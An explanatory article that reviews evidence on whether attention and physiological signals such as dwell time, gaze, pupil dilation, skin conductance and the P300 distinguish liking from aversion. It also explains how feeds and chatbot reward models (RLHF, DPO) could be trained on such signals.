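# Attention signals that do not separate liking from aversion, and what happens when AI systems are trained on them

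## What is an attention signal, and why train on one?

An attention signal is any measure of how much something draws or holds a person's attention. Examples include where the eyes rest, how long an item stays on the screen (its dwell time), how wide the pupils open, and how large a brain wave occurs when something striking appears. Social media companies use these signals as a stand-in for what people like, and researchers have begun to train chatbots on them. The signals show that something mattered to a person, but often not whether the person liked or disliked it.

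Suppose someone scrolling through a feed stops to watch a video of a car crash and afterwards wishes they had not seen it. The feed's software logs eight seconds of viewing for the crash and two for a friend's holiday picture just above it. If the software ranks posts by expected viewing time, it will favour the crash over the picture and show more crashes. Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, gave almost the same example in a New York Times interview, *'The Internet Is Broken'* (Streitfeld, 2017). In the passage that NextDraft's *140 Character Assassination* reprinted, Williams says that every driver looks at a roadside crash, and that the internet responds by supplying more crashes, as if the drivers had asked for them.

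### Valence, arousal and sign

Psychologists commonly describe an emotional response along two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is whether the person finds the thing pleasant or unpleasant, and arousal is how strong the response is in either case. A last-minute goal for one's own team and a near miss on the motorway both produce high arousal, but the goal is pleasant and the near miss is unpleasant. A warm bath and a grey afternoon in a waiting room also differ in valence, but both produce low arousal.

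An unsigned signal rises for both positive and negative responses, so its size does not reveal valence. A signed signal moves in different directions for the two. For example, suppose the crash video scores −6 on a valence scale from −10 to +10, and a video of a family reunion scores +6. A perfectly unsigned signal would give the absolute value, 6, for both videos, while a perfectly signed one would give −6 and +6. Real measures are messier, since a signal can lean toward one valence on average and still be wrong in many individual cases.

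Whether a signal has a sign is separate from whether the person meant to send it. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a survey reply. Implicit feedback is information about a person's reaction drawn from their behaviour or physiology, without asking them. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) uses "implicit" only for social cues, such as facial expression and tone of voice, and calls biological signals "intrinsic".

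Poole and Lee also define feedback in general as conveying the "goodness" or "badness" of a system's behaviour. Some implicit feedback fits this definition. A user who types "no, that's wrong, try again" has expressed dissatisfaction without being asked. The P300 is a positive voltage on the scalp about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a rare, relevant or striking event. Poole and Lee link it to surprise and attention, and a surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so the P300 fits the definition less well.

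### What a long look may reflect

Developers of feeds and chatbots hope that people look at something for a long time because they enjoy looking at it. Enjoyment is a poor explanation for why people watch the crash video, and there are at least three other reasons a person might keep looking.

The viewer may keep watching to find out whether anyone was hurt. People can want something without getting any pleasure from it, as when they urgently open an envelope of test results. Alarm also holds attention, because a possible danger is worth watching whether or not anybody likes it. Some of the eight seconds may also be time spent making out shaky footage. Similarly, a reader who goes back over a paragraph because it is confusing adds as much dwell time as one who goes back to enjoy it.

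*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews systems that add eye-tracking data to language models. The basic unit is the fixation, a brief pause of the eyes during which a person takes in information. From fixations, researchers compute measures such as total reading time and the number of fixations on each word. Developers have used measures of this kind to detect sarcasm, hate speech and false statements by AI models, and to predict which answers people prefer. These systems also use the text itself, so they need not rely on gaze data alone. But a measure that helps detect hate speech in one system and predict preferred answers in another can hardly be a measure of liking alone. It looks much more like a measure of mental processing, which has many causes.

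Endorsement, a person's considered judgement that they want to be shown something, is different from liking it. Someone can enjoy an hour of celebrity gossip but wish the feed had left it out, or dislike a reminder about an overdue tax return but be glad it came. So even a signal that clearly separates liking from aversion can fail to capture endorsement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, and found that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right.

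### From signal to training target

Turning a signal into a training target takes four steps. Developers record the signal, convert it into a label or score, fit a model that predicts the score, and then choose or change a system's outputs so that the prediction comes out as high as possible. Han and colleagues describe the whole sequence for the heart emoji, or "love reaction", which users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding a reply. (The paper calls this feedback implicit, although nobody leaves a heart without meaning to.)

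Meta's software logged which replies received a heart. The researchers gave those replies the label 1 and all others the label 0, and assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. On these they trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts how good people find an output and whose score developers then use to train another model. Theirs was a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that outputs, in place of text, a probability $p$ that the reply will get a heart. Training minimised the cross-entropy

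$$-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,],$$

where $y$ is the label. The penalty is small when $p$ is close to the label and grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. For the last step a larger Llama model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and the researchers updated it on the candidates that scored best. They gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, next to fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

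The label is the only part of this procedure that can separate liking from aversion. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it is easy to read as positive, and they advise other developers to apply the same test. Dwell time would fail that test, but a developer could still replace Meta's label, "received a heart", with "stayed on the screen for more than five seconds" without changing any later step. The reward model might predict long looks very accurately, and the system trained on it would then learn to draw them, including the kind people give a crash.

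Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the assumption behind such labels into an equation:

$$Y = Y^{*} \times T$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the log shows an action, such as copying a chatbot's answer; $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the answer; and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a liking in that situation. People copy facts into their notes but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. So $Y = 0$ does not show dislike, and the paper's method estimates how likely an uncopied answer is to have been good. Most of the zeros in Meta's data likewise meant only that the user had not responded. The equation does not allow for the opposite error, where the log shows a 1 for something the user did not like, because $Y$ can be 1 only if $Y^{*}$ is 1. That is a fair approximation for copying, but it is false for the stare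 at the crash, where $Y$ is 1 and $Y^{*}$ is 0.

Feeds sort existing posts rather than write new ones, so they use a ranker in place of a reward model. The ranking code that X (2026) published for its For You feed predicts the probability of 15 actions, including dwelling on the post, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so the score partly separates liking from aversion even though dwell does not. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code, each predicted second of dwell adds 0.004 to a post's score, and the weight on the probability of a like is 0.5. On those figures, eight expected seconds on a crash video add 0.032, as much as a 6.4 percent chance of a like. This raises the score only slightly, but it does so whatever the viewer felt. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left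 dwell out. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the omission in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, arguing that such signals promote material people "can't help rubbernecking".

The standard procedure for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In RLHF, people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to maximise the predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

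Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a chosen one $y^{+}$ and a rejected one $y^{-}$, and train the language model directly on the pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, who use the method on complaints from real conversations, start from a ratio for each answer. Call it $r(y)$: the probability that the model in training gives the answer $y$, divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. A ratio of 2 means that training has made the answer twice as likely. The loss for a pair is then

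$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y^{+}) - \log r(y^{-})]\big).$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how heavily departures from the reference model count. Nothing in the formula depends on why an answer was chosen. If the worse answer is marked as chosen because someone stared at it, appalled, DPO trains the model toward it just as efficiently.

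Gaze can be used in either procedure. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe one system that gives reading measures to an RLHF reward model along with the text, and another that uses gaze to help build the pairs for DPO. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) logged the eye and mouse positions of paid workers about ten times a second as they read chatbot answers. They trained a classifier to predict from those traces which of two answers a worker preferred. It did somewhat better than a model given only the text, and they used its predictions for DPO. They chose the features based on the idea that people spend longer on answers they like, but training the classifier did not require assuming this, because the workers also stated their preferences and those statements served as the labels.

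### Why developers want these signals

Ratings are scarce. Chang and colleagues say that 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the figure is weakly sourced. They take it from the *DRIFT* paper, which cites only a 2024 guide on the website of Nebuly, a software vendor. Han and colleagues report Meta's own count, in which about 0.1 percent of its chatbot's messages receive a love reaction. This is a share of messages rather than users, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Love reactions made up a tenth of Meta's million training examples. If those 100,000 examples included no duplicates, collecting them took roughly 100 million messages, all of which also had a dwell time.

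Wang and colleagues write in *DRIFT* that the people who do rate often hold extreme opinions and may not resemble everyone else. Asking more people for feedback, more often, interrupts whatever they are doing, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent requests lowered satisfaction. Developers can pay annotators to compare answers, and much of RLHF depends on this, but it is expensive. Han and colleagues add that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Behaviour has an advantage here, because it comes from the people the system is supposed to serve, while they are doing their own tasks.

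Search engines and recommender systems faced the same shortage long ago and used clicks instead. Chatbot users seldom click on anything, so Chang and colleagues turned to mouse movement, which a website can log at scale, and to gaze recorded through an ordinary webcam. They concede that success might encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues have another reason to be interested in gaze. Human-written text for training is running short, and they expect that data on how people read could let models learn more from the text there is.

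Some plentiful signals can show whether a user is pleased or displeased, such as the complaints, corrections and rephrasings that users write in the chat itself. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on what users wrote in such follow-ups. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. The data for *DRIFT* came from 88,920 conversations, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled about 12 percent as showing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as showing satisfaction. GPT-4 used criteria it had drawn up from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, so the distinction between satisfaction and dissatisfaction ultimately came from users who had given a rating.

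## Do bodily and brain responses separate pleasant from unpleasant?

People turn toward new or important things by reflex. Their eyes and head move, they sweat slightly more, their pupils widen and their heart briefly slows. Ivan Pavlov described this orienting response in animals that pointed their eyes and ears at any new stimulus, and later researchers included changes in sweating, heartbeat and brain activity in the description. *Orienting and Emotional Perception* (Bradley, Keil and Lang, 2012) reviews experiments that record these changes while people look at photographs.

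Many such experiments use the International Affective Picture System, a library of photographs with published ratings of valence and arousal on nine-point scales. Researchers can use the ratings to choose erotic and violent pictures that differ greatly in valence but hardly at all in arousal, along with pictures of everyday objects for a neutral comparison. An unsigned signal should be about equally large for the erotic and violent pictures, and smaller for the objects.

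Bradley and colleagues expect this result for most parts of the orienting response. In their account, emotion rests on two motivational systems, a defensive one that protects the animal from harm and an appetitive one that draws it toward things like food and sex. Activity in either system starts the same early steps of taking in more information and preparing to act, so a person who glimpses either a snake or a lover needs a better look.

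### Sweat, pupils and heartbeat

To measure skin conductance, researchers attach two electrodes to the fingers or palm and pass a tiny current between them. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, which raises the reading, measured in microsiemens. Bradley and colleagues report that skin conductance rose modestly for novel neutral pictures and significantly more for pleasant and unpleasant ones, with the largest rises for the most arousing pictures of both kinds.

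Pupil size, which a camera can record, behaves in much the same way. The pupil briefly constricts in response to the light from the picture, then dilates more for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. The response to light complicates measurement, because a change in screen brightness can alter pupil size whatever the picture shows.

Pupils and sweat glands respond alike because the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls both. Bradley and colleagues propose that when the visual cortex detects something significant, it activates the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, which signals the hypothalamus to set off the sympathetic response. The pupil reacts faster than the sweat glands. Both responses show how strongly the body is preparing to act, but the action could be approach or escape.

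Heart rate comes closest to separating pleasant from unpleasant. The heart slows briefly after any novel stimulus, which chest electrodes can detect as longer gaps between beats. Emotional pictures can make the slowing deeper and longer, particularly when they are unpleasant. But the heart slows for pleasant pictures too, so a moderate slowing might come from a mildly unpleasant picture or a very exciting pleasant one.

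Two further findings make heart rate hard to interpret outside the laboratory. The slowing soon disappears when a picture is repeated, which suggests that it reflects taking in new information. It also reverses when a person has to act, so a change in the direction of heart rate can reflect preparation for action. Bradley and colleagues describe an experiment in which a series of pictures signalled that a reward or a loss was getting closer, and the outcome depended on how fast the participant responded. Skin conductance rose throughout, while the heart slowed progressively until it was nearly time to respond, then sped up.

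### The P300 and the late positive potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single picture is a few microvolts (millionths of a volt) and is hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers show many pictures, line up the recordings at the moment each picture appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the pictures tends to cancel out, leaving a wave called an event-related potential. The P300, or P3, is one part of this wave.

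The classic way to produce a P300 is the oddball experiment. A participant might hear a long run of identical low tones with an occasional high tone, and count the high ones. The high tones produce a large P300 over the top and back of the head, and the common low tones produce a much smaller one. The participant doesn't need to like or dislike either tone, and when the low tones are the rare ones, they produce the large P300 instead.

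The high tone gets the larger response because it is rare and the participant has to count it. *The Functional Role of Individual-Alpha Based Frontal Asymmetry* (Suo, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists probability, task difficulty and the allocation of mental resources among the factors that affect the P300. A common interpretation is that the P300 reflects a person's limited attention going to whatever currently matters. High tones matter to participants because they were told to count them, but a picture of an attack matters without any instruction.

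The late positive potential is a longer wave that follows the P300 over roughly the same part of the head. Bradley and colleagues call its increase for emotional pictures the most reliable effect of emotion on these brain waves. It is largest for the pictures people rate most arousing, whether erotic or violent. Making a neutral picture relevant to a task also enlarges it. Unlike the slowing of the heart, it stays larger for emotional pictures even after many repetitions, so it is unlikely to depend on novelty alone.

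Researchers can also measure how much attention a picture leaves for other things by playing a short, irrelevant tone while someone looks at the picture and recording the P300 to the tone. That P300 is smaller during pleasant and unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, and the larger the late positive potential to the picture, the smaller the P300 to the tone. People are also slower to press a button when they hear the tone, especially just after the picture appears. So an emotional picture can raise one P300 and lower another, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

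The visual cortex responds similarly. Bradley and colleagues describe an experiment in which pictures flickered ten times a second, producing a brain rhythm at the same rate. The rhythm was stronger for erotic couples, families, mutilated bodies and attack scenes than for everyday people and objects.

Even pictures shown for only 80 milliseconds can have these effects. *Electrophysiological Responses to Rapidly-Presented Affective Stimuli Predict Individual Differences in Subsequent Attention* (Song, Oh and Lee, 2022) reported usable EEG from 26 people who saw such pictures. Both the P300 and the late positive potential were larger for erotic and horror pictures than for neutral ones. Skin conductance rose reliably only for horror pictures, so the erotic pictures were arousing by the EEG measures but not reliably so by skin conductance.

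### Experiments in which valence mattered

Suo and colleagues found that unpleasant pictures produced a larger P300 than pleasant ones, measured as the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds. They also produced a larger late positive potential between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. These differences appeared even though the unpleasant and pleasant sets had almost identical arousal ratings, 5.75 and 5.72. Thirty-six undergraduates viewed 62 pictures of each kind, plus 62 neutral ones, for a second each.

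The difference in the P300 came from half the participants. Before showing the pictures, the researchers recorded each person's resting brain activity and divided the group by which side of the front of the brain was relatively more active. The 18 people with more activity on the left had a larger P300 to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant or neutral ones. Among the 18 with more activity on the right, the P300 did not differ significantly between the three kinds of picture.

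The overall result may have another explanation. The unpleasant pictures had an average valence of 1.99, about 3.1 points below the neutral set, while the pleasant ones averaged 7.25, about 2.2 points above it. An unsigned signal that tracked distance from neutral would therefore also have been larger for the unpleasant pictures. Matching arousal does not remove this problem. Each kind of picture also came in its own block, and Suo and colleagues do not report varying the order of the blocks, so changes in attention over the session may have contributed.

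Feng, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Course of the Influence of Valence and Arousal*, varied both dimensions. They showed 21 people pictures with coloured frames for 300 milliseconds and asked only for the colour of the frame, so that the participants had no reason to study the picture. The average peak of the P3, in microvolts, was:

| | High arousal | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 6.12 | 7.00 |
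| Unpleasant | 7.28 | 5.99 |

Unpleasant pictures produced a larger P3 than pleasant ones when the pictures were exciting, but a smaller one when they were calm. This interaction between valence and arousal appeared only over the right side of the head. Averaged across arousal, the P3 was nearly the same for pleasant and unpleasant pictures, at about 6.6 in both rows. A large P3 in this experiment could therefore come from an exciting unpleasant picture or a calm pleasant one.

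Feng and colleagues offer an explanation of this pattern based on a model by the psychologist John Cacioppo. In the model, the appetitive system responds more than the defensive one when stimulation is weak, which encourages exploration, but the defensive system's response rises more steeply as stimulation increases. The pattern would then make sense for an animal that benefits from approaching mild novelties and reacting strongly to serious threats. They also discuss an earlier proposal that people initially treat high arousal as a sign of danger. Exciting unpleasant pictures and calm pleasant ones would then be consistent, and easier to evaluate than exciting pleasant or calm unpleasant ones. The experiment does not show which account is right. By contrast, another wave, over the back of the head at 200 to 300 milliseconds, was larger for high arousal and showed no significant effect of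 valence.

A response at the front of the head came closer to separating pleasant from unpleasant. *Dissociable Effects of Valence and Arousal on Different Subtypes of Old/New Effect* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) analysed recordings from 27 students who looked at photographs and rated the valence and arousal of each, then sorted the pictures by each student's own ratings. Between 350 and 800 milliseconds, a slow frontal wave was more positive for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant ones, and arousal had no significant effect on it. Between 500 and 800 milliseconds, the wave over the middle and back of the head was larger for high-arousal pictures, and valence had no significant effect.

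The frontal wave may still not be a sign of liking. Xu and colleagues excluded neutral pictures from the analysis, so their comparison does not show whether pleasant and unpleasant pictures push the wave in opposite directions. They cite earlier work in which the wave was more positive for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant or neutral ones, which suggests a response mainly to pleasant pictures. They interpret the wave as a sign that people are thinking about a picture's meaning and storing the picture in memory. If so, something else that prompted the same thinking might produce the wave without giving pleasure.

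### Fear, disgust and baby faces

Unpleasant things do not all affect attention in the same way. Examining a threat can be useful, while the natural response to rotten food is to block it out. Researchers have looked for this difference in the P1, a positive wave over the visual areas at the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears.

Studies comparing fear and disgust conflict on how the two affect the P1, an early brain response to images. When pictures were reduced to their fine detail, fear enhanced the P1 and disgust suppressed it, and activity in the visual cortex diverged in the same way at around 120 milliseconds. *Spatial Attention Effects of Disgusted and Fearful Faces* instead reported a larger P1 for disgusted faces than for fearful or neutral ones, whether or not people were attending to the faces. The later P3 was larger for both disgust and fear when people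 attended to the faces, so by then the two emotions had a similar effect.

The conflicting results may be partly due to the kind of picture used. A disgusted face shows another person's reaction, and might warn viewers without disgusting them. Either way, a difference in P1 between fear and disgust is a difference between two unpleasant emotions. If disgust does suppress the early response, a small P1 could come from strong aversion, and a system that treated a small response as indifference would miss that aversion.

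Pleasant things can also capture attention this early. *Beyond Fear* (2008) tested 20 people on a dot-probe task, in which pictures appear briefly, followed by a target either where the emotional picture was or elsewhere. A larger P1, an early brain response, to a target in the emotional picture's place indicates that attention had already gone there. Angry faces and baby faces changed the P1 in highly similar ways, and the analysis suggested that the same process amplified the response in both cases. The result supports the idea that attention goes to whatever is relevant to a person's needs, since an angry adult and a baby may both require a response.

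### A negativity bias for news

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) tested responses to real television news, which is a more ordinary thing to look at than photographs of mutilation and erotica. In the study, 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents watched seven BBC stories while wearing sensors on their fingers. Skin conductance and heart rate variability were both higher on average during negative stories than during positive ones, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*.

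Responses varied a lot around the average. Roughly two in five participants showed no bias or responded more strongly to positive news. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in nine of the 17 countries.

Dubèl and colleagues repeated the skin conductance part of the study in the Netherlands with 97 people and four of the original videos. Two were negative, about a fire that destroyed a town in Peru and food shortages in Niger, and two were positive, about zoo gorillas being released into the wild and an 11-year-old who makes stop-motion films. The estimated effect of negativity was not statistically significant, at 0.019 in standardised units compared with 0.042 in the original. The difference between the two estimates was not significant either, and combining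 the data left a small positive effect. Even in the original data, the full model, which also included time and the order of the stories, explained only about 0.5 percent of the variation in changes in skin conductance.

The Dutch participants rated the positive videos as more arousing than the negative ones, at 6.45 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale. Average skin conductance during a video had almost no correlation with the arousal reported afterwards (0.03). Participants' valence ratings clearly separated positive from negative news, as did activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, though less sharply.

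The evidence supports a weak tendency, on average, for skin conductance to rise more during bad news. It does not show that negativity itself is the cause. Dubèl and colleagues point out that Soroka and colleagues varied how negative the stories were without separately controlling how arousing they were. A news service that chose stories to maximise skin conductance would probably shift toward bad news overall, but for many viewers it would shift toward good news or not shift at all.

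### From an average to one person's response

A difference between averages can be real and still be almost useless for interpreting a single response. If the background activity in one recording has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and varies independently from one recording to the next, then the average of $n$ recordings has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suo and colleagues averaged about 50 clean recordings for each kind of picture, which cuts the background activity to about a seventh. A system that has to react to one picture at a time does not get this reduction.

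Feng and colleagues found that the P3 was on average 1.16 microvolts larger for exciting unpleasant pictures than for exciting pleasant ones. A program could use this gap to label a picture unpleasant whenever the P3 is above the midpoint between the two averages. If a particular person reliably shows the gap, and background activity in a single recording has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the program will be right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If it can average 50 responses to pictures of the same kind, it will be right about 66 percent of the time. The 10 microvolts is only an illustration, but accuracy from a single response stays close to guessing whenever the background is much larger than the gap.

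The calculation also makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary use, because it assumes the program already knows the person is looking at an exciting picture. In practice, the P300 might come from a rare sound, a word the person was searching for, or a calm picture they like. A larger signal would not help the program tell these apart, since each can produce a real P300.

Group averages can also hide consistent differences between people. If half of a group responds more to pleasant pictures and half to unpleasant ones, the averages may be equal even though each person's responses partly distinguish the two. Suo and colleagues found a milder case, in which one half of the group showed a negativity effect and the other half did not. A program might separate pleasant from unpleasant better after learning one person's pattern, but it would first need examples of that person's responses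 labeled as pleasant or unpleasant.

Published ratings cannot fully show whether a particular person finds a picture pleasant. Xu and colleagues compared categories based on the standard ratings of their pictures with categories based on each participant's own ratings. For most participants, only 30 to 50 percent of the pictures in a category stayed there. Some pictures moved between high and low arousal, which need not mean that people disagreed about what was pleasant. But in the researchers' example, a picture of a dog may delight one person and leave another unmoved.

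Song and colleagues found information about individuals in these signals. After each picture, participants reported the direction of an arrow as quickly as possible. People with a strong P300 to erotic pictures tended to respond more slowly afterwards, while those with a strong P300 to horror pictures tended to respond faster. A classifier could predict from the P300, late positive potential and skin conductance whether a person would speed up or slow down. But the researchers trained it separately for erotica and for horror, so its predictions did not require distinguishing between the two.

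## Does looking longer mean liking more?

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, tracked people's eyes as they decided which of two faces was more attractive. Participants looked at both faces about equally at first, then spent more and more time looking at the one they were about to pick. Wolf, Ounjai and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluative Processing of Food Images*, describe the imbalance as reliable more than half a second before the choice and nearly total at the moment of choosing.

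Shimojo and colleagues named this the gaze cascade and explained it as a feedback loop in which looking at a face makes it more appealing, and the added appeal attracts more looking. Two of their results fit this explanation. The drift was much weaker when people judged the shape of the faces instead of their attractiveness, and preferences shifted with gaze when the experimenters controlled how long participants looked at each face. Showing a face for longer had no such effect if people did not move their eyes to it. Caltech's *The length of the gaze affects human preferences, new study shows* takes this to mean that the eye movement itself matters, although Wolf and colleagues cite later experiments in which looking time affected preferences whether or not the eyes moved.

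The cascade also appeared when people compared abstract shapes, and other researchers have since found it with landscapes, wine bottles and snacks. So gaze predicts which of two things a person will choose. But in all these tasks, the thing people liked was also the answer to the question they were asked, and they may have looked at it for either reason.

### Choosing what you dislike

To test whether looking longer reflects liking, Schotter and colleagues (2010) showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the one they liked, the one they disliked, the older one or the newer one. When people first encountered the photographs, they looked longer at the one they went on to pick for three of the questions, but showed no such bias when picking the one they disliked.

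Schotter and colleagues propose that people look longer both at whatever helps them answer the question and at what they like. Suppose, for illustration, that each effect adds 50 milliseconds to a look. When people are asked which photograph they like, both effects favour the same photograph, so it gains 100 milliseconds. When they are asked about age, the chosen photograph gains only 50, because the older photograph is as likely as not to be the one they like more, and liking therefore adds nothing on average. When they are asked which photograph they dislike, each photograph gains 50 milliseconds, one from the question and the other from liking, so the difference is zero. The age judgements provide separate evidence for the effect of the question, since the bias there depended on whether the photographs were in colour, which is a clue to age.

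Mitsuda and Glaholt (2014), in *Gaze bias during visual preference judgments*, tested liking and disliking again. They showed 48 male students pairs of female faces or pairs of similar scenes and asked them to pick the picture they liked or the one they disliked. In both tasks, students looked longer over the whole decision at the picture they picked, though the bias was larger when they were picking what they liked. So in the "dislike" task, students usually looked longer at the picture they liked less.

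The evidence for an early effect of liking is weaker. Mitsuda and Glaholt found a longer first look at the chosen picture only when students picked the face they liked, and they suspect that this was partly due to the number of looks students took. The first look tends to be short, and the last usually falls on the picture the person picks. If someone looks only twice, the rejected picture therefore tends to get the shorter look, regardless of how the person feels about either picture. Decisions with only two looks were more common under the "like" instruction, which could create a difference between the tasks even if liking had no early effect. A closer analysis of the timing still found that the bias was present by the second-to-last look under "like" but only in the last look under "dislike".

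Even that may reflect practice rather than a pull toward liked things. The students took longer over the "dislike" decisions, and Mitsuda and Glaholt suggest that people are more used to picking what they like. Other experiments suggest that where people look depends mostly on the question they are asked. In 2009, Glaholt and Reingold found almost the same gaze bias when people judged how recent or how typical a photograph was as when they judged which they preferred. Wolf and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Laan and colleagues in which people looked longer at the item they were about to name as their least preferred. A program that tracks someone's eyes can often predict which of two items the person will pick, but interpreting that choice requires knowing what they were asked to pick.

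### A model of looking and choosing

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010, puts the connection between gaze and choice into numbers. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, set it out as follows. A person deciding between an option on the left and one on the right keeps a running balance of evidence, which starts at 0. If the balance reaches +1 the person chooses left, and if it reaches −1 the person chooses right. At each small step in time the balance changes by some random noise plus a drift $\mu$, which depends on where the person is looking:

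$$
\mu = \begin{cases} d\,(V_L - \theta V_R) & \text{when looking left} \\ d\,(\theta V_L - V_R) & \text{when looking right} \end{cases}
$$

$V_L$ and $V_R$ are the values of the two options to that person, and $d$ sets how fast evidence builds up. The discount $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the value of whichever option the person is not looking at. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze makes no difference. In choices between pleasant things, researchers usually estimate $\theta$ at less than 1.

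Eum and colleagues illustrate the model with $d = 0.003$ and $\theta = 0.52$. Suppose both options are worth 1. While the person looks left, each step adds

$$0.003 \times (1 - 0.52 \times 1) = 0.00144,$$

so the balance moves toward choosing left. When the person looks right, it moves toward right at the same rate. The options are equally good, and gaze tips the choice toward the one the person looks at more.

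Now suppose both are worth −1. While the person looks left, each step adds

$$0.003 \times (-1 - 0.52 \times (-1)) = -0.00144,$$

and the balance moves toward choosing right. The discount brings the unattended value closer to zero, which makes a good thing seem less good and a bad thing seem less bad. Without noise, about 700 steps of unbroken staring at the left option would lead the person to choose it in the first case and reject it in the second.

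If people worked this way, gaze would be more informative than it seems. A developer who knew both where someone looked and what they chose could check whether the person looked longer at the options they chose or the ones they rejected, and so learn whether the person liked the options.

### Experiments with unpleasant options

In an early experiment, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008, *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*) controlled how long people looked at each of two items before choosing between them. When people had looked at an item for longer, they were 6 to 11 percent more likely to choose it if it was appetitive, such as an appealing food, but 7 percent less likely if it was aversive. Because the experimenters set the looking times, the result suggests that attention changed the choices.

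Xu, Zommara and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement*, that negative information can make people less likely to choose the thing it draws attention to. They flashed a face on one side of the screen, then showed an abstract shape on each side and asked which shape people preferred. With 1.5 seconds to answer, people whose attention had gone to a disgusted face picked the shape on the other side 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent after a happy face and 55 percent after a neutral one. The expression may therefore account for only a small part of the effect.

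Eum and colleagues also expected a reversal but did not find one. In their first experiment, 72 people chose between pairs of lotteries, with 200 choices about gains and 200 about losses. Each lottery was a circle of 100 dots, with coloured dots showing the chance of winning or losing ten dollars. In the second experiment, 50 people chose between lotteries written as numbers, which made it harder to switch to a different way of comparing them for losses. Participants could look wherever they wanted and take as long as they wanted, and the experimenters later played out some of the lotteries for real money.

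In both experiments, people tended to choose the lottery they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last. This held for both gains and losses, and the size of the bias did not differ significantly between them. This does not prove that the biases are equal, but the model predicted that the bias would reverse for losses, not just shrink, and Eum and colleagues saw no sign of a reversal in either experiment. They settled on their analysis using half of each group of participants, then repeated it on the other half and got the same result.

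Their preferred explanation is that people rescale values to fit the situation before comparing them:

$$f(V) = \frac{V - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Here $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the worst and best values available in that context. In the first experiment, the chance of losing ten dollars ran from 45 to 55 percent, so the average outcome of a losing lottery ran from −$4.50 to −$5.50. Rescaling turns −$4.50 into 1 and −$5.50 into 0, so a lottery with a 50 percent chance of losing ten dollars gets 0.5. A lottery with a 50 percent chance of *winning* ten dollars also gets 0.5, since the average gains ran from $4.50 to $5.50. No value is negative after rescaling, so the discount works as it does for gains, and looking at a lottery makes choosing it more likely.

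Response times provide some support for this account. If gaze discounts rescaled values, people should decide faster when both options are near the top of the range, because the discount then has more value to act on. Among the losses, people in both experiments decided faster when both lotteries were relatively mild. Among the gains, the effect was clear only in the first experiment.

Gaze may also add a bonus to whatever option a person is looking at, regardless of its value. Eum and colleagues estimated that in the experiment with dots, this bonus was about as large as the effect of a typical difference in value between two lotteries. It was much smaller when the lotteries appeared as numbers. Where the bonus is large, part of the link between looking and choosing does not depend on the option's value.

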